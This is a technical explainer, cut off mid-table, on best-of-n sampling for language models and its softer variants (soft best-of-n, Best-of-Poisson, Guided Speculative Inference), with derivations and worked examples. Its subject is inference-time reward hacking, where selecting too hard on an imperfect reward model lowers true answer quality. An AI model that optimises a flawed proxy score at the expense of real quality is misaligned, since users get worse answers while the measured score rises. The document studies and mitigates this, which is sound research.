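# Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune: alternatives to always picking the top-scoring answer

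## Why picking the top-scoring answer can lower quality

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This only requires extra computation when answering, and the results often match those of training that uses far more computation. But the score is an imperfect estimate of quality, so beyond some number of candidates, the top-scoring answer can get worse as the number grows. Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson are two variants that favor high scores less strongly, and HedgeTune is a procedure for choosing how strongly to favor them.

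The basic method has four steps.

1. Choose a number of candidates, n.
2. Draw n answers to the prompt, independently, from the unmodified language model (the reference model).
3. Score each answer with a reward model, which is a model that developers have trained, usually on human comparisons between pairs of answers, to output a number for how good an answer is.
4. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

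With n = 1 there is no selection, and the user simply gets an answer from the reference model.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the winner's curse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward from the true reward in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which a computer can calculate for every candidate answer. The true reward, or gold reward, is the quality the user wants, such as correctness or helpfulness. Experimenters measure it with a better judge or with a checkable outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The two rewards differ because good human labels are scarce and goals like safety are hard to turn into a single number.

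Selecting on an imperfect score leads to the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank projects by estimated value. Suppose each score equals the answer's quality plus an error that averages zero. Because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected maximum of the scores is at least as large as the maximum of the expected scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026) applies this argument to randomized experiments in which the experimenter adopts the treatment with the best measured result.

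If three answers all have a quality of zero and the errors in their scores follow a standard normal distribution, the highest score averages 0.85. With 100 such answers, it averages 2.51. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) reports this pattern in robot control, where selection increasingly favoured candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores as the number of candidates grew.

Overestimation does not by itself make the chosen answer worse. In the example with equal answers, quality stays at zero for every n, and only the estimate is wrong. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when answers differ in quality, quality has an upper limit, and the error is independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, expected quality keeps rising towards the best possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, it levels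 off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t distribution, it eventually returns to the reference model's average, because a very high score then nearly always reflects a very large error and gives almost no information about the answer's quality. The winner's curse can therefore occur while quality steadily improves, and quality declines only if the reward model is also unreliable among its own highest scores.

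### Score percentiles

That condition can be stated exactly using the score percentile u, which is the rank of an answer's proxy reward among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of the reference model's answers. If no two answers share a score and no single answer is very likely, the percentile of a randomly drawn answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues assume this in their theory.

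The best of n answers has a percentile of at most u only if all n answers do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the returned percentile:

p(u) = n·u^(n−1)

This density concentrates near 1 quickly as n grows. At n = 64, about 47 percent of returned answers come from the top one percent of the reference model's output.

Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank, so any transformation that preserves their order, such as doubling every score or replacing each with its exponential, leaves the winning answer unchanged. This is convenient because a reward that people reveal only through comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") has no natural scale, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Soft selection lacks this property because its probabilities also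 depend on the gaps between scores.

Now let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. The expected true reward under best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

An additional candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores all the earlier ones, in which case it replaces the previous winner with an answer at a higher percentile. If Q rises all the way to u = 1, this replacement helps on average, so V rises with every candidate. If Q turns down near u = 1, the replacement starts to lower quality on average once n is large enough for most winners to come from the region where Q is falling. A fault in the top one percent of scores therefore has little effect at n = 5, when about 5% of winners come from that region, but a large effect at n = 500, when more than 99% do.

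Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for this fault in public pools of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 learned reward models. In six of the 65 task and model combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. All six involved the same code-generation benchmark. With one of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, choosing the top-scoring answer lowered correctness from two candidates on. The other four tasks had no such failure, though pools of 32 answers cannot rule out one at larger n.

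### How far selection moves the model

Selecting harder also moves the output further from what the reference model would normally write. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution q of selected answers and the reference distribution p, it is

KL(q‖p) = E[ln(q(y)/p(y))], with y drawn from q

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as q concentrates on answers that p rarely produces. Researchers want it small because a model that stays close to the reference model should keep most of its other abilities. It is only a rough guide to whether the model does, since Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found large differences in answer length between models, and the KL estimates did not reflect those differences.

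For best-of-n the calculation in percentiles takes one line. The reference density is 1 and the selected density is n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is ln n + (n−1)·E[ln u]. Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

ln n − (n−1)/n

Many papers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The expression gives 3.62 nats at n = 100. The error comes from treating percentiles as continuous when a few answers carry most of the probability.

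For long free-form answers, the bound is usually close to the true value. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is below 0.02 nats when n = 100 and δ is one in a million. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same upper bound differently, using the theory of order statistics, and extended it to other measures of divergence.

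### The tilted distribution

Best-of-n is one way of trading proxy reward against KL divergence, and there is a theoretical optimum to compare it with. Take the objective of making

E[proxy reward] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π_ref)

as large as possible, where π is the distribution of answers to be chosen, π_ref is the reference distribution and 1/β is the price of moving away from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a language model against a reward model, pursues this objective. The solution is the tilted distribution

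π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z(β)

in which r(y) is the proxy reward of answer y, and Z(β) is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(β·r(y)) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see that it is optimal, rewrite the objective as (1/β)·[ln Z(β) − KL(π‖π_β)]. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_β. It follows that no other distribution reaches a higher expected proxy reward at the same KL divergence. The symbols vary between papers: Khalaf and colleagues write λ for the inverse temperature β, while Beirami and colleagues use β for the price, which is 1/β here.

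Drawing an answer from this distribution is difficult because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas the reward model scores finished answers. To choose the next token with the right probability, a program would have to add up the weights of every answer that could follow from each option. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10^470 continuations to score.

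Drawing whole answers and discarding some of them avoids that sum. If the highest possible score is known, each answer can be accepted with probability exp(β·(score − highest score)), and the accepted answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. When the proxy reward is the percentile itself, getting one accepted answer takes β/(1 − e^(−β)) draws on average, or about 10 at β = 10. However, finding the percentiles for a new prompt requires first drawing many answers to it, and the number of draws needed to get an accepted answer has no fixed limit.

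Best-of-n is close to optimal at raising the reward it uses to rank answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch measured success by win rate, the chance that a selected answer scores at least as high as a fresh one from the reference model. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), which is never more than one percentage point below the best achievable at the same KL divergence. But when the ranking reward is a proxy that misranks its top answers, best-of-n is also efficient at reaching those misranked answers.

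### The hacking threshold, and an example to keep

Khalaf and colleagues call the resulting decline inference-time reward hacking. Here θ is the setting of a selection method, such as n, and increasing it raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. They define hacking as occurring when some value θ† gives a higher expected true reward than every larger θ, even though proxy reward and divergence keep rising. The hacking threshold is the value of θ at which true reward begins to decline. They also argue that true reward under best-of-n can have at most one peak, which would make the threshold unique.

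An example from their appendix can be solved by hand. The proxy reward is the percentile u itself, and the true reward is

r_true(u) = u¹²·(1−u)/C

The constant C, about 0.0294, scales the curve so that its highest value is 1. True reward rises with the proxy reward over most of the range, peaks at u = 12/13 (about 0.92), and falls to zero at u = 1. The reward model thus ranks the bottom 92 percent of answers correctly and the rest in exactly the wrong order. Integrating against the best-of-n density gives

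V(n) = (n/C)·[1/(n+12) − 1/(n+13)] = n / (C·(n+12)·(n+13))

| Candidates n | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.923 | 1.57 | 0.679 |
| 13 | 0.929 | 1.64 | 0.679 |
| 39 | 0.975 | 2.69 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 0.268 |
| 156 | 0.994 | 4.06 | 0.187 |

The expected true reward peaks at n = √156, about 12.5, if n can be fractional, and the whole numbers 12 and 13 tie exactly. At 100 candidates, half of the returned answers have a percentile above 0.993, where the true reward is below 0.22. At 156 candidates, the expected true reward is the same as for a single unselected answer, and beyond 156 it is lower. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would see steady improvement.

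The example also shows a slip in the printed definition, which takes the largest θ† that meets the condition. Here n = 20 and n = 1,000 also meet it, because in each case every larger n gives a lower true reward, so there is no largest value. The peak is the smallest value that qualifies, which is how Khalaf and colleagues use the term in the rest of the paper.

Khalaf and colleagues call the remedy hedging, which means selecting less sharply than if the proxy reward were all that mattered. The obvious way to do this is to draw fewer candidates, but n can only change in whole steps. Going from one candidate to two raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19 nats with nothing in between, and in their conference slides they describe best-of-n as coarse for this reason. Randomness allows finer control. Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed and randomizes which candidate it returns, with probabilities that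 rise with the proxy reward at a steepness set by β. Best-of-Poisson always returns the top scorer but randomizes how many candidates it draws, using one plus a Poisson random number whose mean μ can have any positive value.

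## Soft best-of-n: sampling by exponentiated reward

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n answers exactly as best-of-n does, but then selects one at random, using weights, instead of always picking the top scorer. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, credit the method to Verdun and colleagues (2025), and Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also credit Jinnai and colleagues (2024). Once each answer y has its proxy reward r(y), the selection takes two steps.

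1. Give each answer the weight w(y) = exp(β·r(y)).
2. Return one of the n answers at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all n weights.

At β = 0 every weight is 1, so all candidates are equally likely to win and the user gets an ordinary answer from the reference model, however many candidates the program drew. As β rises, the top scorer's weight grows without limit relative to the others, and at β = ∞ the method is best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues note that a β of minus infinity would return the worst candidate. Verdun and colleagues divide the reward by a temperature λ, which is 1/β, while Aminian and colleagues call β itself the temperature. An infinite temperature thus means no selection in Verdun and colleagues' paper but best-of-n in Aminian and colleagues'.

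Suppose the reference model has written four answers, with proxy rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their chances of winning are as follows.

| Candidate | Proxy reward | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 16.6% | 2.0% | under 0.001% |
| B | 0.5 | 22.5% | 8.8% | 0.03% |
| C | 0.7 | 27.4% | 24.0% | 1.8% |
| D | 0.9 | 33.5% | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| Expected proxy reward | | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

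To select a candidate, a program lays the four probabilities end to end and picks a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is 0.30. At β = 1, candidate B covers the range from 0.166 to 0.391, so the program selects B. At β = 5, the same number falls in C's range, from 0.108 to 0.348. At β = 20, D covers everything above 0.018, so the program selects D.

### Adding noise to the scores

There is a second way to run the same lottery, which Aminian and colleagues mention as another motivation for the method. Add independent random noise to each candidate's score, then take the maximum. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as G = −ln(−ln U), with U uniform between 0 and 1. The rule is then to return the candidate with the largest value of

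r(y) + G/β

This "Gumbel-max trick" follows from a property of exponential waiting times. Suppose each candidate has an alarm clock that rings after an exponentially distributed time, at a rate equal to the candidate's weight. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the soft best-of-n probability. A clock with rate w rings at time E/w, where E is a standard exponential random number. Minus the logarithm of that time is ln w − ln E, which equals β·r + G, so the first clock to ring belongs to the candidate with the largest noisy score.

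Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so the noise added to the rewards has a standard deviation of 1.28/β, which is 1.28 at β = 1, 0.26 at β = 5 and 0.06 at β = 20. The four rewards in the example span 0.7. At β = 1 the noise therefore outweighs the differences between them, while at β = 20 it mainly affects the choice between answers with nearly equal rewards. Soft best-of-n is best-of-n with noise deliberately added to the rewards, so that small differences between high scores don't settle the outcome.

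### Descent from importance sampling

Donald Rubin described the weighted lottery in the late 1980s as sampling-importance-resampling, a way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly (the target) by using one that is easy to sample (the proposal). The statistician draws n items from the proposal, weights each by the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

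Here the proposal is the reference model and the target is the tilted distribution, so the ratio of target to proposal is exp(β·r(y))/Z(β). The program doesn't have to compute Z(β), a sum over every possible answer, because it is the same for all candidates and cancels when each weight is divided by the sum of the weights. The sampling is only approximate, because a pool of n candidates can only approximate a distribution over all answers.

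### The scale of the rewards

The ratio of two candidates' chances of being picked is exp(β times the gap between their rewards). Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change this ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can only be interpreted if the scale of the rewards is known.

Developers can apply soft best-of-n to raw scores, scores standardized within each prompt (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation), or percentiles. Each choice gives a different selection rule, even at the same β. The table shows the chance of selecting the top candidate at β = 5, for the pool above and for one in which the reward model gives all the answers nearly the same score. The percentiles are estimated from ranks within the pool, as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

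| Raw scores in the pool | Raw | Standardized | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 65% | 98% | 72% |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 27% | 99% | 72% |

With raw scores, answers with nearly equal rewards have nearly equal odds of being picked. Standardizing changes this, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.011 is the same as raising β from 5 to about 450, so trivial gaps decide the outcome. Percentiles fix the sharpness of selection in advance for every prompt but ignore how large the gaps are. None of the three is right in general. Raw scores use the size of the gaps, which helps if it is informative about true quality. Percentiles are safer if the reward model's scale varies from prompt to prompt.

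### The exact output distribution

How close does soft best-of-n come to the tilted distribution? Verdun and colleagues begin with a formula for the probability that the method returns a particular answer y. The answer can come back from any of the n positions in the pool, and by symmetry each position contributes equally. So the probability is n times the chance that candidate 1 is y and wins the lottery:

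π_n(y) = π_ref(y)·w(y)·E[ n / (w(y) + w(Y₁) + … + w(Yₙ₋₁)) ]

The expectation is over the other n − 1 candidates, which are drawn independently from the reference model. When n = 1, there are no other candidates, so w(y) cancels and the formula reduces to π_ref. As n grows, the average weight in the pool approaches Z, the reference model's average weight, and the formula approaches π_ref(y)·w(y)/Z, which is the tilted distribution π_β. For n in between, a very high-scoring answer's own weight increases the denominator, so soft best-of-n returns it less often than sampling from the tilted distribution would.

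Two applications of Jensen's inequality turn this formula into a bound. Since 1/x is a convex function, replacing the random weights by their average can only lower the expectation. This gives

π_n(y) ≥ π_β(y) / [1 + (w(y)/Z − 1)/n]

Next, take the logarithm of π_β(y)/π_n(y) and average it over the tilted distribution. Because the logarithm is concave, moving the average inside it can only raise the result:

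KL(π_β‖π_n) ≤ ln(1 + CV²/n)

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean when answers come from the reference model. If a few rare answers hold most of the total weight, CV is large and the pool needs many candidates. This divergence measures how far the output still is from its target, not how far it is from the reference model.

An example with three possible answers shows the convergence. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Setting β = 2.197 makes their weights 1, 3 and 9.

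| Candidates n | Reward 0 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 | KL from the tilted distribution | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.382 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.154 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.046 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.284 | 0.557 | 0.00006 | 0.009 |
| ∞ (tilted) | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.563 | 0 | 0 |

Raising β at a fixed n instead moves the distribution toward that of best-of-n. With four candidates and β = ∞, the probabilities are 0.063, 0.347 and 0.590, the same as for best-of-4. The best answer's probability cannot go higher with four candidates, because the reference model does not generate that answer in 41 percent of pools. If n were also infinite, the best answer would always be chosen.

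### How many candidates the guarantee calls for

Verdun and colleagues show that CV² is at most sinh²(β/2) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. This bound is about 37/n at β = 5 and about 5,500/n at β = 10. With 100 candidates, it guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats only for β up to about 3.7.

These figures describe the worst possible prompt, which is unusual. At β = 10, about one answer in 22,000 to this prompt has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The tilted distribution returns the rare answer half the time. Fewer than one in 200 pools of 100 candidates contain it, so no way of choosing among the candidates can come close to that rate.

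Percentiles behave far better. Their distribution under the reference model is uniform on every prompt, and for uniform rewards the coefficient of variation has an exact form:

CV² = (β/2)·coth(β/2) − 1

This grows only in proportion to β. It is 1.5 at β = 5 and 4.0 at β = 10, compared with a worst case of 5,500 at β = 10, and 100 candidates suffice for 0.1 nats up to a β of about 22. Standardized scores can give much larger values. If they follow a normal distribution, CV² is exp(β²) − 1, which is about 70 billion at β = 5. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the theory covers a realistic number of candidates.

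Verdun and colleagues also bound the loss in expected proxy reward. Let M = exp(β)/Z − 1, which compares the largest possible weight with the average one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward of soft best-of-n falls short of the tilted distribution's by a fraction of at most

M/(M + n)

The proof follows from the inequality above. No weight exceeds exp(β), so π_n(y) is at least n/(n + M) times π_β(y) for every answer. Since rewards are never negative, the expected reward under π_n is also at least that fraction of the expected reward under π_β. In the three-answer example, M is 1.81. At n = 4 the bound allows a shortfall of 31 percent, and the actual shortfall is 17 percent. At n = 100 the figures are 1.8 and 0.5 percent. These results concern only the proxy reward. The effect on true reward when the two disagree is a separate question of regret.

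### Can the 1/n rate be improved?

Verdun and colleagues also claim that, at a fixed β, the divergence from the tilted distribution cannot shrink faster than 1/n. The three-answer table casts doubt on this, since the divergence falls by a factor of about 800 as n rises by a factor of 25, from 4 to 100.

The paper's own example shows that its formula overstates the divergence. The example has two possible answers, with rewards 0 and 1, and the derived divergence is CV²/n plus smaller terms. Suppose both answers are equally likely and β = 1. The tilted distribution returns the better answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. With n = 2, a quarter of pools contain only the better answer, a quarter contain only the worse one, and in the remaining half the better answer is chosen with probability 0.731. Soft best-of-2 therefore returns the better answer with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731 =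 0.616. The actual divergence between the two distributions is 0.030 nats, but the formula gives 0.107. The ratio between these values grows with n.

| Candidates n | Exact KL | CV²/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.00093 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.0000085 | 0.0021 |

Going from 10 to 100 candidates divides the exact divergence by about 109, which matches a rate of 1/n². The error is in the derivation's expansion of π_n. One term, from the random variation of the weights in the pool, is of order 1/n². The formula multiplies this term by n, which makes it of order 1/n, but the result is still treated as order 1/n². The approximate probabilities that remain do not add up to 1, and at n = 2 they total 0.944. To leading order, the missing probability is CV²/n, the same as the divergence given in the derivation.

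With the term restored, the leading part of the divergence is

KL(π_β‖π_n) ≈ V/(2n²)

where V is the variance of w(y)/Z when y comes from the tilted distribution. The general reason is that when two distributions differ by a small amount, their divergence depends on the square of the difference, because the first-order terms cancel if both add up to 1. An error of order 1/n in the probabilities means a divergence of order 1/n².

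A companion theorem has the same problem. It states that the total variation distance between the output and the tilted distribution (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers) is at least a constant divided by √(n − 1). For large n, this contradicts the inequality used for the reward bound, π_n(y) ≥ n/(n + M) · π_β(y), which implies that the distance is at most M/(M + n), a bound that shrinks as 1/n. In the two-answer example, the distance is 0.0018 at n = 100. The error in the proof of the lower bound is that it replaces 1/(1 − δ + c), which is above 1 for large n, with 1 − δ/2, which is below 1.

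Other work on importance sampling agrees with the faster rate. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum noise, derives that the average error of an estimate using normalized weights falls as 1/n. This result covers probabilities too, if the estimated quantity is 1 when the answer is in a given set and 0 otherwise. The confusion may come from a related 1/√n rate, which describes how much such an estimate varies from one pool to the next. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the standard formula for this variance. For the weights used here, it is proportional to (1 + CV²)/n, so the typical fluctuation falls as 1/√n. A single pool can therefore be quite unrepresentative, but soft best-of-n draws a new pool for every answer, so most of the fluctuation averages out.

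The upper bounds on divergence and reward for single answers still hold, and convergence is faster than the claim implied. But the faster rate applies only when n is well above the largest value of w(y)/Z. When rewards are percentiles and β = 10, that value is 10, and the divergence at n = 100 is about 0.0004 nats. For the worst-case prompt it is about 11,000, so a few hundred candidates are too few to get the faster rate.

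### How far the output moves from the reference model

A developer who worries about a faulty reward model cares at least as much about the distance from the reference model. Phan and colleagues proved that, for any number of candidates,

KL(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π_β‖π_ref)

The output of soft best-of-n is never further from the reference model than the tilted distribution is, whereas the divergence of best-of-n keeps growing roughly as ln n − 1. With percentiles as rewards, the limit is 0.65 nats at β = 5 and 1.30 nats at β = 10, which are about the divergences of best-of-4 and best-of-9. Drawing 1,000 candidates at β = 10 therefore moves the output no further from the reference model than returning the best of nine. More candidates bring the output closer to the tilted distribution but can't push it past the limit. This protects against too large an n, though too large a β sets the limit too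 high.

Phan and colleagues also give a second upper limit, which needs only the normalized weights. For one pool, compute

ln n − H

where H is the entropy of the n winning probabilities, −Σ p·ln p. Averaged over many pools, this is never below the true divergence from the reference model. For the pool of four candidates at the start, it is 0.03 nats at β = 1, 0.47 at β = 5 and 1.29 at β = 20, against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. They prove that the average can exceed the tilted distribution's divergence by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and their numerical search suggests that the true maximum excess is nearer 0.15.

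An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues depends only on n, β and the largest possible reward R, and approaches β·R as n grows. With percentiles as rewards (so R = 1) and β = 10, that limit is 10 nats, nearly eight times the true ceiling. Phan and colleagues tested the bound on a model with eight possible answers, changing which answers had high rewards while keeping the model's probabilities, the range of rewards, β and n fixed. The output distribution moved little when the high rewards went to answers the model already favoured, and much further when they went to rare ones. The entropy average followed the exact divergence closely across these cases, while the earlier bound was the same for all of them.

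### Whole answers and pieces

The formulas so far treat an answer as a single item, but a long answer can require a very large number of candidates. Verdun and colleagues study this in a simplified setting where an answer consists of m pieces, the reference model writes the pieces independently, and the reward is the average of the pieces' rewards.

If an answer has 1,000 pieces, each good with probability one half, and the reward is the fraction that are good, nearly all answers score close to 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that such an average is far from its mean, the chance that an answer reaches 0.6 is at most exp(−20), or about one in 485 million. Best-of-n on whole answers would therefore need hundreds of millions of candidates to reach 0.6. If we instead generate two candidates for each piece and keep the better one, a piece is bad only if both candidates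 are bad. The expected reward is then 0.75, and we have generated only twice as much text as a single answer contains. Selecting by piece is more efficient because it can combine good pieces from different candidates, so they don't all have to occur in the same one.

The same holds for soft selection. Suppose each piece should have a tilt of b, so that the weight of a piece with reward r is exp(b·r). The reward of a whole answer is an average over m pieces, so matching this tilt takes β = b·m, and the weight of the whole answer is the product of its pieces' weights. If CV₁ is the coefficient of variation for one piece, then for the whole answer

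1 + CV² = (1 + CV₁²)^m

Verdun and colleagues print a different expression, in which CV² equals CV₁² raised to the power m. This cannot be right, because it can give an upper bound smaller than the true distance. With ten two-valued pieces and b = 1, CV₁² is 0.21. At n = 1, soft best-of-n is just the reference model, whose distance from the tilted distribution is 1.11 nats. The printed expression gives a bound of 0.0000002 nats, while the corrected one gives 1.94 nats. Their conclusion that the requirement grows exponentially with length still holds after the correction.

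For 100 such pieces, the corrected bound guarantees a divergence of 0.1 nats with about 2.4 billion whole answers. Selecting by piece gives the same guarantee with 214 candidates per piece. The bound for whole answers is pessimistic, but the number needed does grow exponentially with length. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) cites an earlier result that importance sampling becomes accurate once the number of samples passes roughly exp(KL(π_β‖π_ref)). For the 100-piece answer, the exponent is 11.1, so the cutoff is about 66,000 answers. This cutoff is approximate because the log-weights still vary by several nats at this length. Doubling the length squares the cutoff, to more than four billion.

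In real text, words depend on what came before, so a piece that looks good by itself may lead the answer into a dead end. Picking each piece by its immediate score then no longer gives the tilted distribution over whole answers. The method also needs a process reward model, which can score unfinished answers, and must run it on every candidate for every piece. In the 1,000-piece example, keeping the better of two candidates for each piece moves the output about 131 nats from the reference model, farther than selection among whole answers could reach in practice. A systematic error in the process reward model would therefore do its damage at a much smaller n than when selecting among whole answers.

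Another way around the problem is to change where the candidates come from. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the vectors that enter the language model's last layer. They generate a batch of whole answers, weight each by its exponentiated reward and a correction for how the noise was drawn, then shift the centre of the noise towards the high-weight answers before generating the next batch. They do this because plain importance sampling may need too many samples in such a large space. The method reached higher rewards than best-of-n with the same number of answers. But it still returns the highest-scoring answer from all the batches, so it raises the proxy reward more efficiently without softening the final choice.

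### Guided Speculative Inference

Even when applied piece by piece, soft best-of-n requires the language model to write every candidate. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) reduce this computation by having a small "draft" model write most of the text. Each piece is a reasoning step that ends at a blank line. For each step, the method does the following.

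1. The draft model writes n candidates for the next step.
2. The large model computes how probable it would have been to write each of them. This takes one pass over finished text, which is much faster than writing.
3. Each candidate gets an adjusted reward, r + (1/β)·ln(π_large/π_draft).
4. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate using the adjusted rewards.
5. If the chosen candidate's adjusted reward is at least a threshold of 0.5, it joins the answer. Otherwise the large model writes n candidates of its own, and soft best-of-n picks one using the ordinary rewards.

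The adjustment is importance sampling again. Exponentiating β times the adjusted reward gives exp(β·r)·π_large/π_draft, which is the correct weight for approximating the large model's tilted distribution with candidates from the draft model. A step loses weight if the draft model assigns it a much higher probability than the large model does, even if the reward model gives it a high score.

Geuter and colleagues tested the method on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with two pairs of models from the Qwen family and a process reward model that scores from 0 to 1. It was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model alone, and more accurate than an earlier method that accepts or rejects draft steps on the reward only. The earlier method accepted 95 to 98 percent of draft steps, while the new one accepted 77 to 92 percent. Compared with soft best-of-n with the large model,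 the new method cut the total time per question by up to 28 percent. With a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, a 14-billion-parameter large model and 16 candidates, it produced 51 percent more steps per second and was 3 percent less accurate in relative terms. The reward model took up a considerable part of the running time, so a smaller one would increase the savings. In one example, the adjustment caused the method to reject correct steps because the large model would have worded them differently.

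The theoretical guarantee does not cover these experiments. Geuter and colleagues prove that the version without step 5 approaches the large model's tilted distribution, provided that n grows in proportion to exp(2β). Their experiments used β = 20 and at most 256 candidates per step. At that β, even if the draft and large models were identical, the theorem would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ candidates per step to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. They cite the similar accuracy of the two approaches on some datasets as empirical support for the theorem, but two quite different distributions can give the right answer equally often. On this reward scale, β = 20 also makes the method behave much like ordinary best-of-n when the candidates' scores are well apart. A candidate that scores 0.2 higher than another is 55 times as likely to be chosen, and the choice is uncertain only when the scores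 differ by a few hundredths.

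## Best-of-Poisson: drawing a random number of candidates

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β, and its output is close to the tilted distribution only if n is large enough for the chosen β. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, a four-step alternative with a single setting, the Poisson rate μ.

1. Choose a rate μ greater than 0.
2. Draw a whole number k from the Poisson distribution with mean μ, which produces k with probability e^(−μ)·μᵏ/k!.
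3. Draw k + 1 answers from the reference model, independently.
4. Score them all and return the one with the highest proxy reward.

At μ = 3, the program draws one answer for 5 percent of requests, two for 15 percent, three for 22 percent, four for 22 percent and five or more for 35 percent. The average is four, or μ + 1. The number of answers doesn't depend on the prompt or the scores.

The algorithm adds one draw to the Poisson number because that number can be zero, which would leave no answer to return. A zero occurs with probability e^(−μ). The conference slides by Khalaf and colleagues leave out the extra draw, so a developer who followed them exactly would return no answer to about 37 percent of prompts at μ = 1.

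### The distribution of the selected answer

The derivation starts like the one for best-of-n. The returned answer has a score percentile of at most u only if every candidate does. For the one guaranteed candidate, the probability of this is u. For the k others it is uᵏ, which has to be averaged over the Poisson distribution:

Σₖ e^(−μ)·(μᵏ/k!)·uᵏ = e^(−μ)·Σₖ (μu)ᵏ/k! = e^(−μ)·e^(μu)

Multiplying the two gives the distribution function

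F(u) = u·exp(−μ(1−u))

and differentiating it gives the density

q(u) = (1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1−u))

The average percentile of the returned answer, which is also its expected proxy reward when rewards are percentiles, is the integral of u·q(u):

1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ²

The reference density is 1, so the KL divergence from the reference model is the average of ln q(u) under q. This logarithm has two parts, ln(1 + μu) and −μ(1−u). The average of the second part follows from the mean. The first requires an integration by parts, and the sum is

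KL = ln(μ+1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1)·[Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1)]/μ

Ei is the exponential integral, available in standard numerical libraries. For large μ, the last term is roughly 1/μ², so the divergence is close to ln(μ+1) − 1. The proof by Khalaf and colleagues contains an incorrect antiderivative, but their final formula is right.

The table compares Best-of-Poisson with best-of-n at the same average number of draws.

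| Average draws | μ | Mean percentile, Best-of-Poisson | Mean percentile, best-of-n | KL, Best-of-Poisson | KL, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.574 | – | 0.033 | – |
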